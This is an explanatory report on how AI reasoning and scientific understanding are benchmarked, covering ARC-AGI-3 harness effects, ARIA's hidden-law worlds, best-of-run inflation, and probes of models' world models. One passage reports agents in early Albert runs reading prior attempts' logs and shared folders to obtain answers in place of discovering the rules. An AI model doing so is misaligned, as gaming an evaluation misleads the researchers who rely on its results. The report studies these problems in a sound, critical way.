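OpenAI had identified the problem in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The model reasoned privately before each move, but the standard harness deleted that reasoning afterwards. At the next turn the model could see its past moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, leaving the model with a shrinking share of its history.

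OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises a long record and continues from the summary. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but the mechanism is easy to understand and the foundation's own results for Astra are consistent with it.

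ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from the standard harness and from a "Provider Adapter", which keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the best run on the standard harness cost $26,000. On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small units of text that models process) and took less than a third of the time.

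| System | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7%, harness not stated |

The later scores on the standard harness come from *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report of 6 December (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize's own table, *Results*, lists 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.5% for Argon, which match Faisal's adapter scores. It also lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2, which presumably came from an adapter too. The ranking depends on the harness, since Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one and GPT-6.2 Astra leads in ARC Prize's table.

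With private reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that this beats Astra's best standard score by 34 points. On the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). A plausible explanation is that a model that can't reason privately puts more of its working into its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

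The standard score is better for comparing models, because every company's model has the same interface. The adapter score is a better guide to what a system could do in a laboratory, where researchers keep their notes from one step to the next. Many reports mistakenly compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with Sol's standard score of 7.8%, and TNW admitted to having done so itself. On the standard score, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

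### Other ways to get a high score

A computer can finish many levels without understanding them. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that maps the game states it has visited and searches systematically for new ones. Without any training, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in an early preview of the benchmark and did much better than agents built on language models. This is why the foundation counts actions as well as finished levels.

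With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, so blind search does not explain its result. It also invented a shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned. In a statement OpenAI published at the launch, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called the result "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, if the private set used for commercial models has 55 games, as the foundation's paper states. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus small bonuses.

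It is harder to rule out that a model has practised on similar puzzles. The foundation believes that developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each of those puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC puzzles' numbers for colours, although the foundation's instructions had not mentioned the puzzles or the numbering.

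A company could likewise generate thousands of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games and train a model on them. The model would then have practice at working out grid games, even though the private games would still be new to it. The foundation attributed Opus 5's gain to better logical reasoning, but outsiders can't check how much practice contributed without knowing what the companies trained on.

Systems can score well in the foundation's open competitions by specialising. Faisal reports that a team called Fields Model reached 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2026, and that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. A model with only 76 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard after training from scratch. A network that small can hold little scientific knowledge, so a moderate score on grid puzzles is not evidence that a system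 could reason about chemistry.

People can also build their own understanding of a game into the harness. A hand-made harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but left it at 0% on another, where the strategy didn't carry over.

A more general remedy is to have the model work like a physicist. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which a model decides what the objects are, writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened, and uses the program to plan. They reported about 99% on the public games, which are the easier ones. The foundation had not verified that figure. Zeng and colleagues also used a different model or setting to rerun the games on which the system had scored below 80, and kept the better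 result.

### Uneven ability

A system has what researchers call "jagged intelligence" if it does very well at some tasks and badly at others that people find no harder. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed an extreme case because it was solving open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on puzzles that ordinary people could finish. The harness explains part of this contrast. With better memory, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which was below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, but not drastically.

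The foundation's paper calls "jagged" an imprecise description of the pattern. It argues that reasoning models do well in fields where they have extensive knowledge and a computer can check answers, because developers can then train them on many chains of successful reasoning. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. The paper says human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the field in this way, but this overstates the contrast, since an expert chemist reasons much better about chemistry than a novice does. Still, if the explanation is broadly right, it is another reason not to expect success in mathematics to carry over to laboratory science.

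The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The games also have clear win conditions, so developers could have trained models on similar ones, but models may equally have become better at reasoning in general. People still describe the newest systems as uneven. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence with gaps.

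### Is there one general ability?

If scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, a single number might summarise how capable a model is. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does this by giving each model *m* an ability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>))).

When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50%. A small improvement near that point can raise the score a lot, but even a big improvement far below it hardly changes the score. A jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore reflect steady progress through the range where the benchmark is most sensitive. The index can't prove that one general ability exists, because the formula assumes it, so the evidence would have to come from how well the formula fits.

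The foundation's results table allows a rough comparison of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, because nine of the models it lists for October and November 2026 have scores on both. The top four are in the same order on both tests, and the rank correlation for all nine is about 0.88, where 1 would mean identical orders. But the gaps between models' scores can differ greatly from one test to the other. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, not far behind Argon's 91.3%, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, against Argon's 97.5%. Differences in harness may explain some of the ARC-AGI-3 gap, but even Argon's standard score was 49.8%.

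The ranking of the leading models also varies by task. In the comparison that Hindustan Times reported, Fable 5.2 came first on a programming benchmark, followed by GPT-6 Astra and then Gemini 4 Carbon. On a benchmark of business workflows, Carbon came first with 53.9%, while Astra scored 41.4%. On a test of controlling a simulated robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and Astra 29.8%.

Models' scores on different tests are correlated enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not enough to predict which leading model will do best at a particular kind of research. The correlation could come from general ability or from spending, since a company that spends more on data, computing and training improves many skills at once, even if its model learns each one separately. A better test of general ability would be a new kind of task that no company had prepared for. ARC-AGI-3 was such a test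 in March 2026, and nearly all the best models failed it, but by September it had been public for six months, which gave companies time to prepare.

### Worlds with invented laws

A hidden-law world is a simulated environment with invented laws that a system must discover by experiment. These laws don't hold in the real world, so even a model trained on all of physics can't look them up.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, built five such worlds to address a common doubt about AI scientists, that a language model can only rearrange rules it has already seen. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (5 June 2026) describes the worlds, which are based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each follows about five rules that would be very unusual on Earth. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in future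 models' training data.

The system that explores these worlds is called Albert. It uses a language model in five roles, with a log of every experiment and a separate store of accumulated knowledge:

1. The Explorer tries the instruments once, at the start, to collect basic observations.
2. The Theorist reads the records and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each.
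3. The Director picks the hypothesis most worth testing, or decides that the theory is complete and submits it.
4. The Technician carries out the chosen experiment and has no say in the plan.
5. The Chronicler condenses old logs when they become too long for the model to read.

The Theorist, Director and Technician repeat their steps until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. Each world has three to six simulated instruments, some of which change the world while others only measure it.

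ARIA tested several models from Google and OpenAI. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in any of the ecology, genetics or physics worlds, and some rules in those worlds were not found by any model. If each world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini at most 16.

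Language models did discover rules that the worlds' designers had made up, including a complete set in chemistry, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the doubt. But a rule can be unlike anything on Earth and still be built from familiar parts, such as an unusual threshold or a reversed effect. ARIA also raises the concern that, if models helped to generate the worlds, the rules might be easy for models to guess. It leaves open whether models can invent categories or hypotheses that go "against the canon".

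GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules in Albert but scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, although both tests involve working out hidden rules by trial. The subject may matter, since the Albert worlds use scientific language and the games use none. Albert also kept a full log of its experiments, while the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's reasoning. The comparison therefore can't show whether GPT-5.5 was unable to infer the rules of the games or only lacked the memory to do it.

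In early runs, Albert sometimes had access to logs from previous attempts or to shared folders, and the agents tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules. Consulting earlier results is sensible in ordinary research, but in a benchmark it is contamination, because the system isn't getting the answers from its own experiments. ARIA responded by isolating each run and restricting its memory. A judge who looked only at the submitted theories could have mistaken a copied answer for a discovery, so judges should ask for a record of every file that a system could open.

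AI models scored ARIA submissions by comparing each theory with the true rules, and people checked many of the results. Partly correct rules earned no credit, but the scoring didn't penalize false rules, so a system could raise its score by listing every rule it suspected. In a real laboratory, other researchers would waste time and money testing the false ones.

ARIA also tested whether extra tools would help. It gave Albert the practical problem of mixing 40 base compounds into the best possible material while paying for each experiment, and ran each set-up 50 times. Letting Albert write its own programs, or carry advice on strategy from one run to the next, helped surprisingly little. Programs were sometimes useful, but sometimes the agent got stuck debugging for a long time. OpenAI's gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from remembering events within a single game, which may matter more than passing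 on general tips between attempts.

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same principle to build DiscoverPhysics, a set of 22 worlds with altered laws of motion. Some have a changed form of gravity, and others contain hidden particles that resemble dark matter. Over a fixed number of rounds, the agent chooses the starting positions and speeds of several bodies and observes noisy records of their movement. It then submits a written explanation and a program that implements the law. An AI judge marks the explanation, while the examiners run the program and compare its predictions with the true motion. Checking both is an advantage over Albert's count of rules because it can expose a theory that sounds right but predicts badly, or a program that predicts well without the agent being able to explain why.

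Wu, Zhang and Zhang's BBQ-Bench tests reasoning without a scientific setting. The system has to identify a hidden function by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Recent models did better than the human testers, and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest. Together with Albert, these results suggest that present models can form and test hypotheses when experiments are quick and the answer has a fixed form. They do less well when several unfamiliar rules operate at once, as in ARIA's ecology, genetics and physics worlds.

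### The effect of reporting the best run

ARIA ran each model three times in each world and reported only the best run, so its scores overstate how well the models usually perform.

Suppose a world has five rules, and a run finds each of them with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The average run finds 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 rules. Let *F*(*k*) be the chance that a run finds at most *k* rules. The best of three runs finds at most *k* only if all three do, which has probability *F*(*k*)³, so the average for the best run is

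[1 − *F*(0)³] + [1 − *F*(1)³] + [1 − *F*(2)³] + [1 − *F*(3)³] + [1 − *F*(4)³].

The values of *F* from 0 to 4 are 0.078, 0.337, 0.683, 0.913 and 0.990, which give an average best-of-three result of 2.9 rules, nearly one more than in a typical run. The chance of finding at least three rules rises from 32% in a single run to 68% in the best of three. With ten runs, the average best result would be 3.7, even though the system was no more capable.

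The inflation is largest for erratic systems. A model that always finds the same two rules and never finds the other three has an average run and a best run of 2.0. A less predictable model with the same average could score 2.9 and appear much better. Nobody can correct for this without the results of every run, so ARIA's figures are best read as what each model could do in a good attempt. Zeng and colleagues reran the weak games and kept the higher score, which inflates their result in a similar way.

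Reporting the best attempt can be reasonable when answers are easy to check, as in mathematics. But ARIA could pick the best of Albert's theories only because it already knew the rules, and a biologist with three conflicting theories would have no known rules to compare them with. The score would be fairer if Albert had to choose which of its three theories to submit before anyone compared them with the answer.

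### What the tests leave out

All of these tests supply a problem that has a solution. Even in ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to infer the goal, a designer chose that goal and made sure that people could reach it. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. A researcher, by contrast, can spend years on a question that turns out to have no answer, or an answer that nobody needs.

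The instruments are also too reliable. Albert's worlds were completely observable, and its tools were software that returned a result whenever the Technician called for one. DiscoverPhysics adds noise, but a program can't reproduce every way a reagent can go bad or a detector can drift out of adjustment. In a real laboratory, an odd reading might be due to a new law or a loose cable, and the researcher has to decide which before building a theory on it.

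William Farr's cholera records contained nothing about the microbe that causes the disease, but the designer of a hidden-law world provides instruments that can reveal its rules. A system could therefore find all 25 of Albert's rules without ever having to suspect that the most important quantity was one it couldn't measure.

The ARC Prize Foundation plans to test something closer to this in ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. Faisal reports that the new tasks will require systems to create new ideas as well as apply known ones. But the foundation will still choose the tasks. To test whether a system knows which questions matter, examiners would have to let it choose its own questions, then find a way to judge that choice before anyone knew how the research would turn out.

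## Measuring whether a system understands a problem as a whole

A model can predict a planet's orbit very accurately without using the law of gravity. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained such a model in 2025 to help measure holistic understanding, the single consistent grasp of a problem that critics say AI systems lack. Accurate predictions couldn't show whether the model had this understanding, so the researchers gave it new tasks and looked at what it carried over from the old one. Most experiments of this kind use small models trained on one subject, so they are better evidence about how to measure understanding than about what the newest systems understand.

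### Philosophical accounts of understanding

Philosophers of science distinguish understanding a subject from knowing facts about it. A student can memorise that tides follow the Moon and that they are strongest at full and new moon without seeing how the two facts are connected. Jonathan Kvanvig argued in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003) that understanding a subject means grasping how the pieces of information about it fit together, including which ones explain others.

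Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science, puts more weight on skill. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) he calls a theory intelligible to scientists if its qualities help them use it. One sign is that they can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. A physicist who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can tell at once that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Intelligibility also depends on who is using the theory. Christiaan Huygens and others of Newton's time could not accept that the Sun pulls on planets across empty space, but later physicists got used to the idea and used it in their explanations.

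De Regt's criterion needs adapting for a machine, because exact calculation is easy for a computer. In 2024, De Regt, Kristian Barman, Sascha Caron and Tom Claassen proposed a benchmark for both people and machines that treats understanding as an ability to answer questions. The questions cover facts, explanations, and how things would differ in other circumstances. The last kind is the hardest to answer from memory.

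Someone judging a scientific claim can set aside whether the system that made it is conscious, because a laboratory can use correct answers about a new disease either way. The philosopher John Searle objected to judging understanding by behaviour, since a system could produce the right answers by following rules that mean nothing to it, and he may be right about conscious understanding.

Understanding also involves knowing which details can safely be left out for a given question. Catherine Elgin pointed out in *True Enough* (2017) that scientists often understand the world through models they know to be false, such as a gas whose molecules take up no space.

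### Signs an examiner can observe

These accounts suggest four signs that an examiner can look for. The table applies them to a planet orbiting a star.

| Sign | Example | How a system could show it without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers to different questions | The planet's speed and the length of its year imply the same mass for the star | It repeats one mistake everywhere |
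| Correct predictions under changed conditions | If the star's mass doubles, the predicted year shortens by the right factor | It met the same change in training |
| Transfer to a new setting | It applies what it learned from planets to a moon or a spacecraft | The new setting is less new than it looks |
| Ignoring the right details | It gives the same orbit for a small planet whether the planet is rock or ice | The detail never mattered in its training data |

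The fourth sign depends on which question the system is answering. A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a system can ignore the mass when predicting the orbit. But the force on the planet is proportional to its mass, so a system that had learned to always ignore the planet's mass would predict the orbit well and get the force wrong.

### A measure of coherence

Consistency is the easiest of these signs to put a number on. Suppose examiners invent a star and give a system a noisy record of one planet moving around it. The star's pull depends on a single constant *k*, the star's mass multiplied by the gravitational constant. The examiners then ask four questions in separate sessions, so that the system can't copy from an earlier answer. Each answer implies a value of *k*:

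- the speed *v* of a planet in a circular orbit at distance 4, from which *k* = *v*²*r*
- the time *T* for one circular orbit at distance 9, from which *k* = 4π²*r*³ / *T*²
- the acceleration *a* towards the star at distance 5, from which *k* = *ar*²
- the speed *u* needed to escape from the star at distance 8, from which *k* = *u*²*r* / 2

A simple measure of incoherence is the spread, which is the standard deviation of the four values divided by their average. Here are the answers three imaginary systems gave when the true value of *k* was 100.

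| Question | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5.0, so *k* = 100 | 5.0, so *k* = 100 | 4.5, so *k* = 81 |
| Orbit time | 17.0, so *k* = 99.6 | 12.0, so *k* = 200 | 18.8, so *k* = 81.4 |
| Acceleration | 4.1, so *k* = 102.5 | 2.0, so *k* = 50 | 3.2, so *k* = 80 |
| Escape speed | 4.9, so *k* = 96.0 | 6.0, so *k* = 144 | 4.5, so *k* = 81 |
| Average *k* | 99.5 | 123.5 | 80.9 |
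| Spread | 2.7% | 52% | 0.7% |

System B answers the first question perfectly and would tie for first on an exam that asked only about speed, but no single star could fit its four answers. System C's answers are the most coherent of the three, but the star they imply is 19% too weak, so the spread can't replace a check against the truth. However, the examiner can calculate the spread without knowing the true value of *k*, so it also works on an unsolved problem, provided the examiner knows how the answers should be related.

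Small errors affect some questions more than others. For example, *k* depends on the square of the speed, so a 5% error in speed becomes an error of about 10% in *k*. The examiner should therefore work out how much spread ordinary rounding and noise would cause. Four questions are also too few for a firm verdict.

A system could do well here by estimating *k* once and putting it into textbook formulas. It would then understand this star, but that wouldn't show it could have found the formulas. To test that ability, examiners could invent a different law of force, as the designers of hidden-law worlds do. They could also tell the system halfway through that the star's mass has doubled, and check that all four implied values double.

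### The street map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that gives good directions has learned a map. They used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan to generate routes between intersections, and wrote each route as a list of directions such as "north" or "east". They then trained models on these lists alone to predict the next direction, without giving them the street network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from the shortest routes, a second from routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and a third from random walks through the streets.

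All three models did very well by the usual measures. The next turn they gave was legal almost 100% of the time, and the first model found the shortest route for 97% of journeys that were not in its training data.

Producing legal next steps is weak evidence that a system understands a problem as a whole. In one variant of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

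The researchers therefore added two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different places, and a continuation is possible from only one of them, the model should allow it only after the route that leads there. A perfect map would score 1 on each test.

| Training routes | Treats the same place alike | Tells different places apart |
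|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random wanderings | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the third model's routes, it contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Random errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to true routes at the same rate as the model made them, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

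The faulty maps led to invalid routes when the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with another legal one. The shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when each step had a 1% chance of a detour, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. The model trained on random wanderings still gave valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced. The model with the most coherent map was also the most robust, which is good evidence that the stricter tests measure something useful.

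Language models showed a similar weakness on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 when it had to recognise that two different sets of clues left the same possibilities open. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this score is weak evidence about current models, but the test would be easy to repeat on them.

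### Retraining a model that predicts orbits

Most scientific problems don't have a fixed set of possible states, the way a road network has a fixed set of places. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to continuous quantities with a test called the inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is the kind of pattern a learning system favours when the data allow several. A physicist who sees a few measured forces will guess a rule involving mass and distance. A model that had learned mechanics from orbits should favour similar rules given a little data on a new task.

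The probe works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict orbits. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.
2. Make 100 small data sets of 100 examples. In each, the correct output follows a simple rule based on the true state of the system, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
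3. Retrain a separate copy of the model on each data set.
4. Give all the copies the same new orbits and compare their outputs for each pair of orbits.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple learning program that receives the true state directly, to show what a good result looks like.

For two orbits *x* and *y*, the comparison in step 4 is

*I*(*x*, *y*) = −average of [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*y*)]²,

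where *m*(*x*) is a copy's output for *x* and the average runs over the 100 copies. The value is 0 if every copy gives both orbits the same output, and it becomes more negative as the outputs move apart. If the model relied on the true state, its values would match the oracle's. They did not. The copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

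Vafa and colleagues then tested the model on gravity itself. According to Newton, the force between a planet of mass *m*₁ and a star of mass *m*₂ at distance *r* is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*².

They retrained the model to predict the forces on the planets of our own solar system, using 1% of the true values as examples, and its predictions were poor. They then retrained it to predict the size of the force across 10,000 simulated systems, and passed its predictions to a symbolic regression program, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions produced five different formulas. One was proportional to sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁), and another, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), did not contain the distance *r*. The oracle's predictions led to Newton's formula every time.

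Symbolic regression returns a formula even for noise, so these formulas don't show that the model had learned laws. The stronger evidence is that, like System B's constant in the example above, the model's formula changed from sample to sample, while the oracle's did not.

The same researchers found a clue to what such models learn instead. They trained models on the board game Othello and then retrained them to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The reconstructed boards often had pieces in the wrong places, yet had exactly the same legal next moves as the real ones. The models had kept only the information their original task required. Models that scored better on the probe also tended to do better at new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces, though the comparison covered only five types of network.

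### Objections to the probe

A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, so no one could work out the force on it from its path alone. Vafa and colleagues largely dealt with this problem. In the test on the size of forces, they gave the model two known values from each system, so it only had to work out how the force changed with distance. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the formula still came out wrong.

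Retraining may also damage the knowledge it is supposed to reveal, because it alters the network's connections and could overwrite what the model had learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes this objection in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics". If so, a failed probe shows that the model did not use physics in the new task, but the model may still have contained some before retraining. Failing to use the physics is still a serious fault in a system meant to do research.

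The examiner also has to decide in advance what the model should have learned. A system might describe motion through energy rather than force and be equally correct. The general probe allows for this because it depends only on which situations the model treats as alike, but such a system is more likely to fail the search for a force formula.

The most obvious limitation is that the orbit model was tiny by current standards, and it had been trained only on coordinates. Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested three large language models of the time: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the rest. The prompt described a planet orbiting the Sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were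 poor. Newton's law surely appeared thousands of times in these models' training data, so a model can know a law and still fail to recognise where it applies. But five systems are a small sample, and newer models have since worked out invented rules in ARIA's simulated worlds.

### Changing the training to recover Newton's law

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford traced much of the orbit model's failure to the way its designers had set it up. The team made three changes.

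The first concerned how the model received positions. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an arbitrary code, so the codes for neighbouring positions started out no more related than those for distant ones. Training only partly fixed this. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the true coordinates from the codes, they got an *R*² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points. A model can hardly learn a law that depends on distance if it can't determine how far apart two things are, so the team gave its own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

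This caused small errors to grow from one prediction to the next until the planet fell into the Sun or flew away. The second change was to add small random errors to the positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from them.

The predictions were now very accurate, but Newton's law still hadn't appeared. A model that could look back at 100 positions had learned to fit an ellipse and continue it. Johannes Kepler had described orbits in the same way, as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them. The third change was to let the model see only the two latest positions. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

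**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)(Δ*t*)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the bend that gravity causes. Because there is so little history to fit a curve to, the most direct way to predict the next position is to calculate the acceleration **a**, the force divided by the planet's mass.

The team used linear probes to check what each model had learned. A linear probe is a simple formula used to estimate a quantity from the numbers inside a network.

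| Positions the model could see | Fit for the force (*R*²) | Fit for the ellipse (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

So a general-purpose network can learn to represent Newtonian force, and the 2025 result did not reflect a fixed limit of the technology. But this doesn't show that the network discovered gravity. People chose to give it two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more. The star also had the same mass in every simulation, so the network could not learn how the force depends on that mass. The network also did not write down a law. The researchers were able to find the force with probes because they knew what to look for, and Liu and colleagues say that an autonomous physicist would need an extra mechanism to search the network and write out the equation.

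The models that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because averaging over many positions reduces the effect of noise. A developer choosing only on accuracy would have picked a model that did not represent the force. Selecting for accuracy can therefore favor models that miss the underlying law, at least when the test data resemble the training data. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian models to do better in truly unfamiliar situations, but describe this as speculation.

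### Looking inside large language models

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, have used similar probes on large language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could use a linear probe to estimate the latitude and longitude of places from a model's internal numbers, as if the model contained a rough map of the world.

But a network can contain information without using it coherently, so a successful probe isn't enough to show that the network represents its subject consistently. In the street-map study, a probe correctly identified the current intersection 91% to 99% of the time in the same models whose maps contained impossible streets.

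Stronger evidence comes from changing something inside the model and seeing whether its answer changes as it should. Anthropic researchers did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features connected with Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model was evidently combining two facts, not just repeating a memorised reply.

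The same study gives a reason to distrust a system's account of its own reasoning. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, its output described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence of understanding unless the examiner can confirm that the system uses the method it describes.

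*The Observer Effect in World Models* describes one study that identified world models inside networks that solve mazes, and another, from 2026, that recovered cause-and-effect relationships from an existing model without retraining it. It also describes a third, which found that real video follows nearly straight paths through a model's internal space, while AI-generated video that breaks the laws of physics follows curved ones. These findings support the view that large networks contain pieces of world models, but they don't show that the pieces form a single consistent model of a scientific field, which holistic understanding would require.

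### A test based on compression

Hector Zenil of King's College London thinks the best sign of understanding is the ability to find a short description of the data. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he called compression "basically the history of science". Astronomers once needed long tables to record the planets' positions, and now a few equations can generate those tables.

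The theory behind this defines the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The digits of π pass standard statistical tests for randomness, but a short program can print any number of them, so their complexity is low. For a truly random sequence, no program that produces it is much shorter than the sequence.

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, a paper that Zenil's team published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, turned this into a test. They gave language models short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that reproduced each one. They sorted correct answers into three types. The worst just copied the sequence, slightly better ones listed the positions of the ones, and the best did neither. If the three types from best to worst make up shares *ρ*₁, *ρ*₂ and *ρ*₃ of a model's answers, its score is

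*φ* = *δ*₁*ρ*₁ + *δ*₂*ρ*₂ / 10 + *δ*₃*ρ*₃ / 100,

where each *δ* is between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of compression.

The scores were extremely low. ChatGPT-4.5 had the highest score of the language models, 0.042. All its answers were correct, but they only listed positions, so *φ* = 0.419 / 10. Several models copied every sequence and scored about 0.008. Many newer ones, including ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, scored zero because none of their answers was correct. The researchers concluded that models can get worse at basic reasoning while improving on tests designed around human abilities.

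There are good reasons to be more cautious about the findings than the two outside experts quoted in King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), which announced an early version. Both welcomed the findings, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models, said the study fitted what he had argued for years.

A model that can do research-level mathematics can easily copy out a short sequence, so a total failure to reproduce any of these sequences suggests a problem with the instructions, the answer format or the marking. The newer models may also have tried to find real formulas and got them wrong, while older ones simply copied. This scoring rule gives a failed attempt at a real formula fewer points than a copy. It's impossible to tell which explanation is right without reading the answers.

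The value of a copy also depends on the sequence. Copying out a random sequence is the shortest way to describe it and therefore the best possible answer, yet it scores at most 0.01. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues claim that their approach can accurately predict a sequence however complex it is. That is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which no method can predict a random sequence.

Their comparison is also one-sided. The only perfect score, 1.000, belongs to the team's own method, which the test also uses to measure complexity. The team writes that this method excels "by design". Zenil also founded a company, Oxford Immune Algorithmics, that promotes an alternative to systems based only on language models. The results may still be right, but independent researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on it.

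Scores rose considerably when the team used ordinary whole numbers instead of zeros and ones. The researchers attribute this to memorised sequences, which is plausible. But most people would also find 1, 4, 9, 16 easier to explain than a string of bits, even if they hadn't memorised the sequence. The team acknowledges that a system could excel at the test and still lack common sense. Zenil has also moved a little towards the view that general intelligence will come from pattern matching and more data. He told Nautilus that this school of thought was "more right than I believed at the beginning".

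### Ways to improve understanding

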